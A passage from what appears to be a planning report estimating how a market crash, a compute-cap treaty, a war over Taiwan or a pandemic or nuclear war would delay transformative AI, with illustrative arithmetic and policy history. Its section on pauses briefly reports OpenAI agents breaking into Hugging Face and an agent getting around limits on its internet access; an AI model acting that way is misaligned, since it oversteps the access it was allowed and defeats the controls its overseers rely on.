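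AI tools would become cheap, since companies with spare chips would rather sell compute at a low price than leave it idle. But some suppliers would disappear, and a clinic that relied on one company's medical assistant could lose it overnight. Health workers would therefore be safer with models they can run on their own machines. By 2045 the surviving companies would probably be few and large. Onwurah notes that after the dot-com bust Microsoft, Google, Amazon and later Facebook bought up potential rivals.

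Relations between the great powers could improve or worsen. American chip makers with unsold stock would press for permission to sell to China, which might ease the dispute over chip exports. But if the Chinese state kept paying for research while American investors withdrew, China could take the lead in AI, and the United States might respond with new military programmes. High unemployment would also tempt governments to raise tariffs, which would make it harder to move food and medicines between countries in an emergency.

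A crash would not make wars or pandemics less dangerous, and it would probably leave health systems and grain reserves with smaller budgets. It could also let more people afford powerful chips while AI companies were cutting the staff who watch for misuse.

A crash could damage public trust in warnings about AI more than a plateau or a shortage would. People would know why progress had slowed after a shortage, but after a crash many would conclude that AI had been a fraud from the start and that its dangers were part of the sales pitch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "very real risks" on the day his company's shares began trading, two months after he had urged the industry to slow down. People who lost their savings might remember those warnings as advertising that made the product sound powerful.

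A market crash would not show that AI had stopped being important or dangerous. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a company can fail to make money from a system that still helps criminals break into hospitals' computer systems. The internet kept changing crime, politics and shopping after internet companies' shares crashed in 2000. But busy officials might still take a crash as a sign that AI mattered less, especially if the best-known warnings had named a year that had already passed.

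A crash could also make some rules easier to pass. Congress tightened corporate accounting law in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Anger at AI companies might bring similar laws, and the companies would have less money to lobby against them. Those laws would probably deal with debt and accounting, though, because problems in those areas would have hurt voters.

The people who kept neural network research going after the 1980s did it partly by calling it something else. The foundation's AI safety graduates might also have to describe their work differently, and look for jobs in software reliability or hospital computer security. They would keep more credibility if their teachers had explained which dangers depend on AI getting much better and which already exist.

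## Estimating the delay from an international pause or compute cap

A crash would slow AI because investors would be protecting their money. Companies and governments could also slow it deliberately, out of fear that it is becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make it safe. "Pause" can mean anything from a two-week halt at one company to a treaty lasting decades, and the delays would vary just as widely.

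### What people mean by a pause

AI companies have sometimes paused some of their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models after a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In late September, it stopped more work on its most capable models because an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. These pauses may have prevented accidents, but by the end of November OpenAI's customers were using a newer model, GPT-6.2. A longer pause by one company would mostly let its rivals catch up.

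A national moratorium has the same weakness on a larger scale. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that thinks superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time rivals need to reach the current frontier. Moving beyond it could take them much longer.

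Governments or companies could also negotiate a slowdown, with longer tests or more time between training runs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two". In the running example, where each year compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold, two extra years would move transformative AI from late 2033 to late 2035. A slowdown of that length would make transformative AI arrive late only if it was otherwise due in 2044 or 2045.

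A treaty with a compute cap could last much longer, because it would bind the countries that might otherwise overtake whoever stopped.

### How a compute cap would work

MIRI's draft uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for how dangerous the resulting system might be. Its authors would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The rules depend on how much compute a run takes, counted in FLOP:

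| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers show inspectors their code and data, use only approved methods, and need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical tools |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

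Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the main limit allows, and even some models trained with far less compute exceed it. Developers could keep running their existing models. There are precedents for a cap below what countries already have, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

To track the chips and enforce the cap, governments would have 120 days to list every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, two years to reach the cap, and about a thousand years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. But someone who hid 1,600 H100s, worth roughly $50 million,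 could reach the cap in a week.

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's description of it. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, which would still let a model answer questions but make large-scale training impractical. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's team suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

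The draft also restricts research that would make training much cheaper, let it run across scattered sites or produce better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. A small group with ordinary computers would be much harder to find, particularly if it pursued a different approach to AI.

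*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a simpler agreement, mainly a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. Governments would also prepare emergency plans, open new communication channels, protect whistleblowers and start negotiating an agency to enforce the rules. This might be easier to sign, since countries could begin before settling how to monitor every chip and researcher. But a cap on compute alone weakens every year as algorithms improve.

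### How caps leak

If a treaty freezes training compute at the start of 2027 but algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the wait under the millionfold assumption from the discussion of shortages is ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(3), or 12.6 years. Transformative AI then arrives in 2039. If limits on research slow the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the wait is 34 years and transformative AI arrives in 2061. A permanent freeze would delay it past 2045 only if algorithms improved less than about 2.1-fold a year.

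Treaties often end, though. The next table assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year after the treaty lapses. Without a treaty, the arrival date is late 2033. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the treaty restrains | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 2036 | 2038 | 2039 | 2039 |
| Compute, with algorithms slowed to 1.5-fold | 2037 | 2041 | 2049 | 2061 |
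| Compute and all algorithmic progress | 2038 | 2043 | 2053 | No arrival |

In this example, a treaty that limits only compute never makes AI late. A treaty that also slows research has to last about 15 years to make AI late, and even a complete halt has to last 12. A five-year treaty would therefore need renewing at least twice.

MIRI's draft lets governments tighten the cap as algorithms improve. But cancelling a threefold yearly improvement means dividing every limit by three each year. After three years, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would fall to about half of one chip. Inspectors would soon have to monitor small offices, and eventually home computers. This problem is MIRI's main reason for also restricting research, which its team admits is normally a bad idea.

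A compute cap would also slow algorithmic research somewhat, even if the treaty didn't cover it, because algorithmic progress seems to depend partly on large training runs. That makes 2039 too early for a cap on compute alone. But AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up again. MIRI's draft focuses on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones. If later models can do much of the research themselves, inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for, which is much harder than detecting a training run.

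A lower threshold would lengthen the delay. MIRI's 10²⁴ limit would push new training runs about 500-fold below Grok 4's, widening the gap in the example from a million-fold to 500-million-fold. Algorithms improving threefold a year would close that gap in early 2045 instead of 2039. The true delay would be shorter, because developers could still build on the larger models they had trained before the treaty.

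### Where the politics stands

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

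Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But in a speech there, Trump ruled out any global regulation that could control or restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

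The talks resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with a joint declaration and shared information, then adds hotlines, notice of large training runs and eventually limits. Neither government has agreed to a limit. They are still arguing over American restrictions on chip exports, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

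In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September promising internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to allowing the evaluators in, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

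The midterm elections in November then gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong law within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. But the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts hearings first and warns that many bills may not become law before the 2028 elections because of Trump's veto, the Senate's 60-vote rule and divisions among Democrats.

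The seat counts support the more cautious view. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that, with a few races undecided, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so they would need at least 34 Republican representatives and 12 senators. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a tough law anyway, since he hates losing and the companies may soften their opposition. But mandatory testing would only delay individual models, probably by months, and wouldn't stop developers from using more compute.

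A president must negotiate a treaty before the Senate can approve it, which takes a two-thirds vote. If Trump keeps to his position, a compute cap could hardly begin before 2029, when the next president takes office. In the running example, two more years of normal growth close part of the gap before the freeze starts, so a treaty that slows algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year would delay AI until 2053 instead of 2061. Governments would also have more chips to find by then.

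### How long earlier restraints lasted

Governments and scientists have held back from technologies before, for periods ranging from months to more than half a century:

| Restraint | Started | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments | 1974 | Less than a year |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | About 14 years |
| Ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles | 1987 | About 32 years |
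| Refusal to clone human babies | Late 1990s | Nearly 30 years so far |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | 1987 | 39 years so far |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 56 years so far |

In the best-known example of scientists stopping their own work, leading biologists asked colleagues in 1974 to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with safety rules, including bans on a few especially dangerous experiments. American officials relaxed most of the rules within about five years, as experience suggested that the work was safer than people had feared. An AI pause could also end because researchers feel reassured, whether correctly or too soon.

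Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby, although no binding global treaty prohibits cloning and some countries have no law against it. Cloning was dangerous for the child and offered little profit, so few people had a reason to break the taboo. Companies expect enormous profits from better AI, so the taboo on cloning is a weak precedent for an AI pause, even though it has lasted a long time.

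The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging, because it restrained a profitable industry. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and later work traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, although a large one needs a great deal of electricity.

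The NPT, which 191 countries have joined, controls a weapon whose key materials are rare and hard to make, much like leading-edge chips. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. The treaty was still useful despite these exceptions. MIRI's standard is stricter because its team thinks a single superintelligent system built anywhere could be catastrophic. But a compute cap could delay transformative AI without meeting that standard, as long as violators stayed far behind.

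A compute cap would also require more of the leading countries than the NPT did, under which five of them kept their weapons. The naval and missile treaties are closer comparisons because the leaders gave up things they already had. Japan withdrew from the naval treaty in the 1930s, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. In the running example, a cap that also slows research must last about 15 years to make AI late. The naval treaty lasted slightly less than that, and the missile treaty lasted twice that long. These are a few selected cases, but they show that major powers can restrain themselves for long enough if both sides think they are better off.

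### Objections to a cap

Critics doubt that countries would keep to a cap. A government that thought its rival was cheating would be tempted to cheat first, and a country that came to see transformative AI as a way to win might leave. MIRI's team replies that chips are easier to control than most technologies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, a single Dutch firm makes the machines that produce them, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also check compliance separately, so neither country would have to take the other's word.

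Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own secret site. A refusal would look suspicious, and the draft would let the other side respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes. It permits the same responses against countries that withdraw, which must first give a year's notice and surrender or disable their large chip clusters. A small country might comply, but threatening a nuclear power would be either not credible or very dangerous, so the treaty would depend mainly on the United States and China continuing to want it.

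Developers might also rush ahead when the cap ended. Suppose a ten-year treaty slows algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, but companies keep adding chips to run the permitted AI services. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 9,500 times larger by the start of 2037. The remaining gap to transformative AI would be about 17,000-fold, and a developer using its old share of that compute could close most of it with its first big training run. Transformative AI would come in 2037 instead of 2041. Safety researchers and governments would have had ten years to prepare, but the final jump in capabilities would be sudden.

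Slower chip production would reduce this danger. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year under the treaty, transformative AI would arrive in about 2040. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps, or ban new AI chips entirely, though hospitals and businesses would then have to share existing chips. MIRI's draft keeps chip production legal to preserve the benefits of new chips for such users. It sets no fixed end date and would lift the restrictions only when conditions are met, such as years of success in making AI systems behave as intended. That is sensible for safety, but it means planners can't tell when the restrictions would end.

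The last major worry is concentration of power. The draft gives the United States and China vetoes over everyone else's AI, along with lists of researchers and a say in what they study. Countries without a powerful model would find it hard to build one, while countries that had already trained one could keep using it. Some supporters of a cap would also let one international laboratory work above the limit. That would concentrate power further, and the laboratory's progress would shorten the delay.

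Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead concentrates power even more, since a private company might build a superintelligent system controlled by perhaps one to ten people. This is a good answer for anyone who expects such a system soon. If AI was going to plateau anyway, the world would have accepted the surveillance for much less benefit. Governments could limit the damage by publishing the inspectors' findings and requiring a new vote every few years, but the treaty could lapse at any of those votes.

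### Life under a long cap

Governments and donors would probably have about as much money as they would if AI progress plateaued, since people could go on using existing AI. Investors would lose heavily at the start, because share prices reflect expectations of better models. Donors with AI shares could therefore be much poorer, even though the wider economy was unharmed. If the US government took chips from their owners, it would also have to compensate them.

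General-purpose AI would change little after the treaty began. It would still get cheaper as factories produced more chips, but more slowly, because the draft also restricts research into better chips. Approved tools for narrow purposes, such as diagnosis, could keep improving. The foundation's clinics might therefore have an excellent tool for reading X-rays but a fifteen-year-old general assistant. Plant breeders in its food project might also get good specialised software.

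This route implies unusually good relations between the great powers, since American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centres for years. Countries that cooperated this closely would probably find it easier to keep trading grain and medicines in an emergency, and the foundation's food project could plan for shared international reserves. But a dispute over a hidden data centre could turn into a military crisis, and the draft's permission to attack such sites would make it worse.

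War between the great powers would be less likely than today while the treaty held. Criminals would not get more capable general models to use in cyberattacks or weapons research, though they could still use models that developers had already released openly. Natural pandemics and volcanic eruptions would be no less likely, so the food and health projects would keep most of their purpose.

Public trust in warnings about AI would probably be high when the treaty began, because world leaders may agree to one only after a serious accident, and many people might have seen AI do real harm. That trust could fade if the treaty worked, because younger voters would remember the restrictions but not the reason for them. An NBC exit poll in 2026 found that 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry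 Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. But people worried about AI for several reasons, and those concerned mainly about electricity bills might not keep supporting a treaty for decades.

The foundation's training project would be in demand at once, because governments would need inspectors who understood chips and training code, officials who could decide which research to allow, and scientists to work on the safety problems that had to be solved before the cap could end. MIRI's draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find and move their chips, so they could hire only people who had trained before the treaty was signed.

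## Estimating the delay from a war over Taiwan

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could slow AI because the factories that make most AI chips would stop. Unlike slowing AI through a compute cap, this would not require the two countries to agree.

### Why so many chips come from one island

Taiwan's main chip maker, TSMC, manufactures processors that other companies design and does most of the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory.

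Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, gives 92%, a figure that dates from 2021. Bloomberg Economics, whose analysis appeared in Insurance Journal (2026), estimates 62% from 2024 factory capacity. The gap probably comes partly from the different dates and partly from different definitions of "advanced".

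The higher figure is the better guide for AI because it is close to TSMC's share of AI processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three of TSMC's plants run the process that most AI chips use. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, so a processor made in another company's factory could still be delayed at that last step.

If China captured these plants undamaged, it would have trouble running them. Five companies sell 70% of the world's chip-making equipment, and foreign suppliers would stop sending spare parts and software. Many engineers would leave or refuse to work. China could therefore stop others from getting TSMC's chips more easily than it could get them for itself.

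Replacing the plants would take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years as the usual time to build a chip factory. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. That estimate could be right for matching TSMC's technology but too short for replacing its output. Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories, but Nvidia would have to redesign its chips to suit them, and neither company has nearly enough spare capacity to replace TSMC's.

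TSMC is also building factories abroad. Its first Arizona factory began mass production in late 2024, and the company said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for its newest processes. But at first, AI processors made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's first Japanese factory, in Kumamoto, and the one it is building in Dresden are for older kinds of chip, used mostly in cars and industry. The new factories will therefore protect carmakers from a loss of Taiwan's chips sooner than they protect AI developers. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German vehicles at risk in 2026 but only about 1 million in 2030.

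China's own production is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips made up about 4% of the computing power that the main chip designers supplied in the first nine months of 2024. Huawei had obtained some of the processors in those chips from TSMC through an intermediary.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could put pressure on Taiwan in several ways, which would affect the chip supply very differently. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for the island, claiming to enforce customs law, and let most of them through. In a blockade, China's navy and air force would stop nearly all traffic. An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes and include a blockade.

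For its 2025 study *Lights Out?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, ran 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan, each covering 20 weeks. According to Defense News (2025), the starting point ranged from coast guard searches to Chinese missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. The researchers also varied whether Japan joined in and whether Taiwan had protected its infrastructure and bought extra cargo ships.

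Taiwan News reported that in almost every scenario a blockade was likely to grow into a larger conflict. Taiwan's weakest point was energy, nearly all of which it imports. Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that electricity might fall to 20% of its normal level, a level at which all manufacturing would stop. Chip production could end even if no missile hit a factory. The games don't show how likely a war is, because the researchers chose the starting points, but they are good evidence that a blockade would be hard to keep small.

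Bloomberg Economics estimated how much output would be lost in the first year of three kinds of crisis:

| Crisis | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The war estimate assumes that trade between the two countries stops completely and that American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. Outside China, makers of advanced electronics lose 75% of their output and other industries that use chips lose 65%. The fighting lasts a year, stays in the Asia-Pacific and never becomes nuclear.

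Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high and others make it too low. Bloomberg's analysts assumed a year of fighting to match their other studies, though they think a few months is plausible. But they left out China's likely ban on exports of critical minerals, and they warn that a crash in AI shares could add to the damage. If every industry that depends on chips stopped, the world would lose more than 15% of its output. A later Bloomberg study put the loss at just over 8%, according to the Central News Agency's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026), so Bloomberg's earlier estimate is best read as near a tenth.

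### How likely a war is

Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of an invasion "low for now" and also gives a total blockade a low probability, but it doesn't put numbers on these risks. It thinks higher tension is the most likely outcome over five years, and that the risk of conflict is rising as China's forces improve.

*The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports that a Chinese military drone entered Taiwanese airspace for the first time in January 2026, above the disputed island of Pratas. In early November, Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map showing more than 100 Chinese naval and other government ships across the western Pacific. According to UA.News, analysts at two American think tanks suspected that the deployment was an unannounced rehearsal for isolating Taiwan.

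Later that month Chen Ming-chi, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, said that people now talked about 2028 as the dangerous year, rather than 2027. According to il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d'assalto e lo spettro dell'invasione*, he feared that China might act if it disliked the result of Taiwan's next presidential election, in January 2028. Chen has reason to keep allies worried, and the feared date has already moved back once. But Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in the same month as the naval activity, so friendly summits are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

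The 15% chance of a war before 2045 in the earlier illustration averages just under 1% a year. A planner who takes Chen's warning seriously would put more of that risk in 2028 and the years just after.

### How far behind the world would fall

Suppose a war starts at the beginning of 2028 and, for four years, cuts the yearly supply of new AI chips to a tenth of its 2027 level, which is roughly what would remain without TSMC. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts recent growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, which is consistent with the 2.5-fold in the running example. The figures that follow are illustrative.

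If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the compute in place when the war begins was installed in the previous year. At a tenth of that rate, each year of war adds 6% of the starting stock. After four years the world has 1.24 times as much compute as it started with. Normal growth would have added that much in under three months, so the world is about 3.8 years behind trend. Epoch AI's older figure of 2.3-fold gives the same answer.

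The lag would be almost as long if factories recovered faster. If additions returned to half their pre-war level in the third year and their full pre-war level in the fourth, the world would still be 3.2 years behind, because with normal growth, additions would by then have reached 39 times that level.

This calculation ignores chip wear. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, the stock would shrink by about an eighth over the four years, and the lag would be slightly more than four years. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer in a shortage, but they could not replace the ones that broke.

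Transformative AI would be delayed by less than the lag in compute, because researchers would keep improving algorithms with the chips they had:

| Chip loss lasts | Compute falls behind trend by | Delay if algorithms improve threefold a year | Delay if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 years | 3.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
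| 10 years | 9.5 years | 4.3 years | 7.8 years |

The first row fits a short crisis. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* includes a conflict lasting only several weeks, and Bloomberg's analysts think undamaged factories might need months to restart exports after a blockade. Even a full year without Taiwan's chips would make little difference to plans for 2045.

In the running example, transformative AI arrives in late 2033 without a war. A ten-year loss moves that to early 2038 if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and to mid-2041 if their progress slows. The slower pace is more realistic, since algorithmic progress depends partly on large experiments. If progress in AI's abilities slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would equal the whole lag in compute, and a ten-year loss would push transformative AI to 2043.

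The table also assumes that compute goes straight back to growing 2.5-fold a year. If factories first returned to their pre-war yearly output and grew from there, the delays would be up to eight months longer.

### Whether war could speed AI up

Wars have greatly sped up the development of some technologies. The Manhattan Project built its first uranium enrichment plants in under two years. A government that feared losing a war might build chip factories faster than any company does in peacetime. It might also fund AI research that investors would not, and ignore objections to data centres.

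The US government could also pool existing chips, since the leading developers use only a minority of them. Suppose it raised one leading developer's share of all chips from 10% to half. In the running example, that fivefold increase would equal about 0.8 years of normal progress and cut a 3.1-year delay to 2.3 years. But the government could do this only once, and hospitals, banks and other AI companies would lose the chips.

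To cancel the delay entirely, researchers would also have to improve algorithms almost fivefold a year for all four years, compared with threefold before the war. Meanwhile, the armed forces would want the same chips for intelligence and planning. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, is about whether military research would speed up AI more than the chip shortage would slow it. One commenter replied that the war would probably be too short for the research to make up for the lost chips. This is only one person's opinion, but the arithmetic supports it.

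Militaries might not prioritise transformative AI in any case. Drones that recognise targets can run on small, cheap chips, and commanders short of missiles will want those drones before a better scientific assistant.

Fear of a war is more likely to speed up AI than the war itself, because governments can spend heavily while TSMC is still operating. But if the United States, China, Japan and Europe each rebuilt a chip industry at public expense after a war, the world might have more chipmaking capacity in the 2040s than it would have had in peace, which would end a long delay sooner.

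### Whether a war would be enough to reach 2045

On these assumptions, a war over Taiwan would not by itself delay transformative AI past the end of 2045. With algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year, the chip loss would have to last almost 16 years to move its arrival from late 2033 to after 2045. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, it would have to last almost 13. Japan, whose cities were in ruins in 1945, regained its pre-war level of output about ten years later, and chip makers in Korea, the United States and Europe would have more to start from.

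A war would matter more if transformative AI was coming later anyway. A four-year loss that delayed it by about three years would make it late if it had been due in 2043. A ten-year loss would make it late if it had been due in mid-2038, which is close to Ord's median.

A late arrival is more likely to come from a war followed by years of poverty and broken trade. If, after the four-year loss, compute and algorithms grew at the slow rates used for shortages, 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold a year respectively, transformative AI would arrive in mid-2045, right at the cutoff. After a ten-year loss, it would arrive in late 2047.

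Such a slow recovery is plausible because the replacement factories would need goods from countries the war had hurt. Most of the fast memory in AI chips comes from South Korea, where Bloomberg Economics expects output to fall by 23% in the first year. It expects a 14.7% fall in Japan, which makes many of the machines and chemicals used in chipmaking. If China and the United States stopped trading for a decade, each would also have to make or find substitutes for the parts it used to import from the other. Investors who had just lost money on AI shares would be slow to fund the new factories and suppliers.

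The 2026 war with Iran shows that a serious war isn't enough to delay AI much if the chip factories survive. Epoch AI reported in April that the war had disrupted about a tenth of the world's oil supply, along with exports of helium, which chip makers need. AI computing capacity kept growing rapidly anyway. A war over Taiwan would hit the factories. It could also turn nuclear, which would cause worse problems than a chip shortage.

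### The world after a war

This route worsens great-power relations, trade and public budgets together, so money moved from one problem to another would not help much.

Governments would collect less tax and spend more on weapons, which would leave less for foreign aid. A country that collects a third of its national income in tax would lose revenue worth about 2% of its pre-war output if its economy shrank by 6.6%. Private donors might also have less to give, since shares in TSMC's ten largest customers, which were worth $14 trillion in early 2026, would fall at once.

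Existing AI models would still work, but the compute to run them would be expensive, and armies and large companies would get it first. New phones and computers would be scarce too. Bloomberg's analysts think smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% once shops had sold their existing stock. The foundation's clinics would need software that ran on the devices they already had, preferably offline.

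Relations between the great powers would be worse than on any other route, except perhaps a wider nuclear war. Treaty inspectors would have no chance of entering data centres, and scientists in the two blocs would share little about AI safety. The balance of AI power might also shift. If the world's supply of new AI chips fell to a tenth of its old level and Huawei still supplied about 4% of the old total, as it did in 2024, it would supply around 40% of the new chips. Export controls on equipment and the loss of TSMC's processors would probably keep the real share lower, but American developers would lose much of their lead in new hardware.

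The danger would outlast the fighting. McGuire and Ottinger forecast in *Formosa* that an invasion would raise the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 by about 1.5 percentage points, 0.9 from nuclear weapons and 0.6 from AI and biological risks. That increase is about a sixth of the 9% total risk that superforecasters estimate. The *Formosa* forecast is one analyst's judgement, and a war could conceivably frighten governments into better agreements, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Even so, the foundation's food project would probably matter more after such a war than on a plateau.

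A war could raise or lower public trust in warnings about AI. People who had seen AI choose targets might take its dangers more seriously, but their governments might see any limit on AI as helping the enemy. The training project's graduates would find plenty of work on military AI and chip controls, but much of it would be secret and little of it international.

Disrupted trade would affect the other two projects most. More than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, and ships would avoid much of East Asia during a war. Medicines, spare parts and fertiliser would arrive late or not at all, so the foundation should store supplies in the countries that will need them, even where a central warehouse would be cheaper.

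## Estimating the delay from a pandemic or nuclear war

A severe pandemic or a nuclear war could stop many industries at once and kill the people who know how to restart them, whereas a war over Taiwan would delay AI mainly by stopping chipmaking. The delay from a pandemic or nuclear war could range from nothing to thousands of years, depending on the damage.

### Four grades of setback

The mildest grade is a shock the size of COVID-19, which killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of humanity. In the second, war or disease wrecks one major economy and leaves the others standing. In the third, at least a tenth of all people die. In the worst, industry collapses everywhere and survivors live on what they can grow and salvage. The table gives rough judgements about each:

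| Setback | Chip making | Electricity | Skilled people and research | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-sized shock | Continues, with shortages | Stays on | Laboratories close for a few months | Under 3 years |
| Loss of a major economy | Falls sharply as suppliers disappear | Fails in the damaged region | Many survivors move abroad or into military work | 5 to 15 years |
| Death of a tenth or more | Advanced chips probably stop for years | Governments ration it | Some specialities lose most of their teachers | Decades |
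| Collapse of industry | Stops | Only small local generators work | Most people spend their time getting food | A century to thousands of years |

COVID-19 hardly slowed AI. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, but chip sales rose by 6 or 7% that year and by about a quarter in 2021, because people at home bought computers. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and private investment in AI roughly doubled in 2021. The pandemic chip shortage also persuaded the US Congress to subsidise chip factories, so COVID-19 may even have brought AI forward a little. A much deadlier disease would be different, since the people who run power stations and chip factories can't work from home and might refuse to come in.

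### Losing a major economy

Post-war Germany and Japan are the best evidence on the second grade. West German industry produced about a third as much in 1946 as in 1936, but had passed the 1936 level by 1950. Japan's recovery took about ten years. Bombing had done more harm to houses and railways than to machine tools, and most skilled workers survived. Both countries also received food and loans from the United States, whose own industry was intact.

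Outside help explains some of Hiroshima's quick recovery too. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were running, and the population recovered within a decade, according to A Happier World's video summary of a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. Japan could send repair crews because most of the country was still functioning. After a war that burned dozens of cities in a week, there might be nobody to send repair crews.

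The effect on AI would depend on which economies were ruined. If a war between Russia and NATO ruined Western Europe, the world would lose ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. TSMC could keep using the machines it had, but could not buy more. If the United States were ruined, most leading AI developers and chip designers would be lost too, though Chinese laboratories would continue and might soon lead.

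### When a large part of humanity dies

Most deaths from a nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the planet for about a decade. Climate, crop and fishery models give these estimates:

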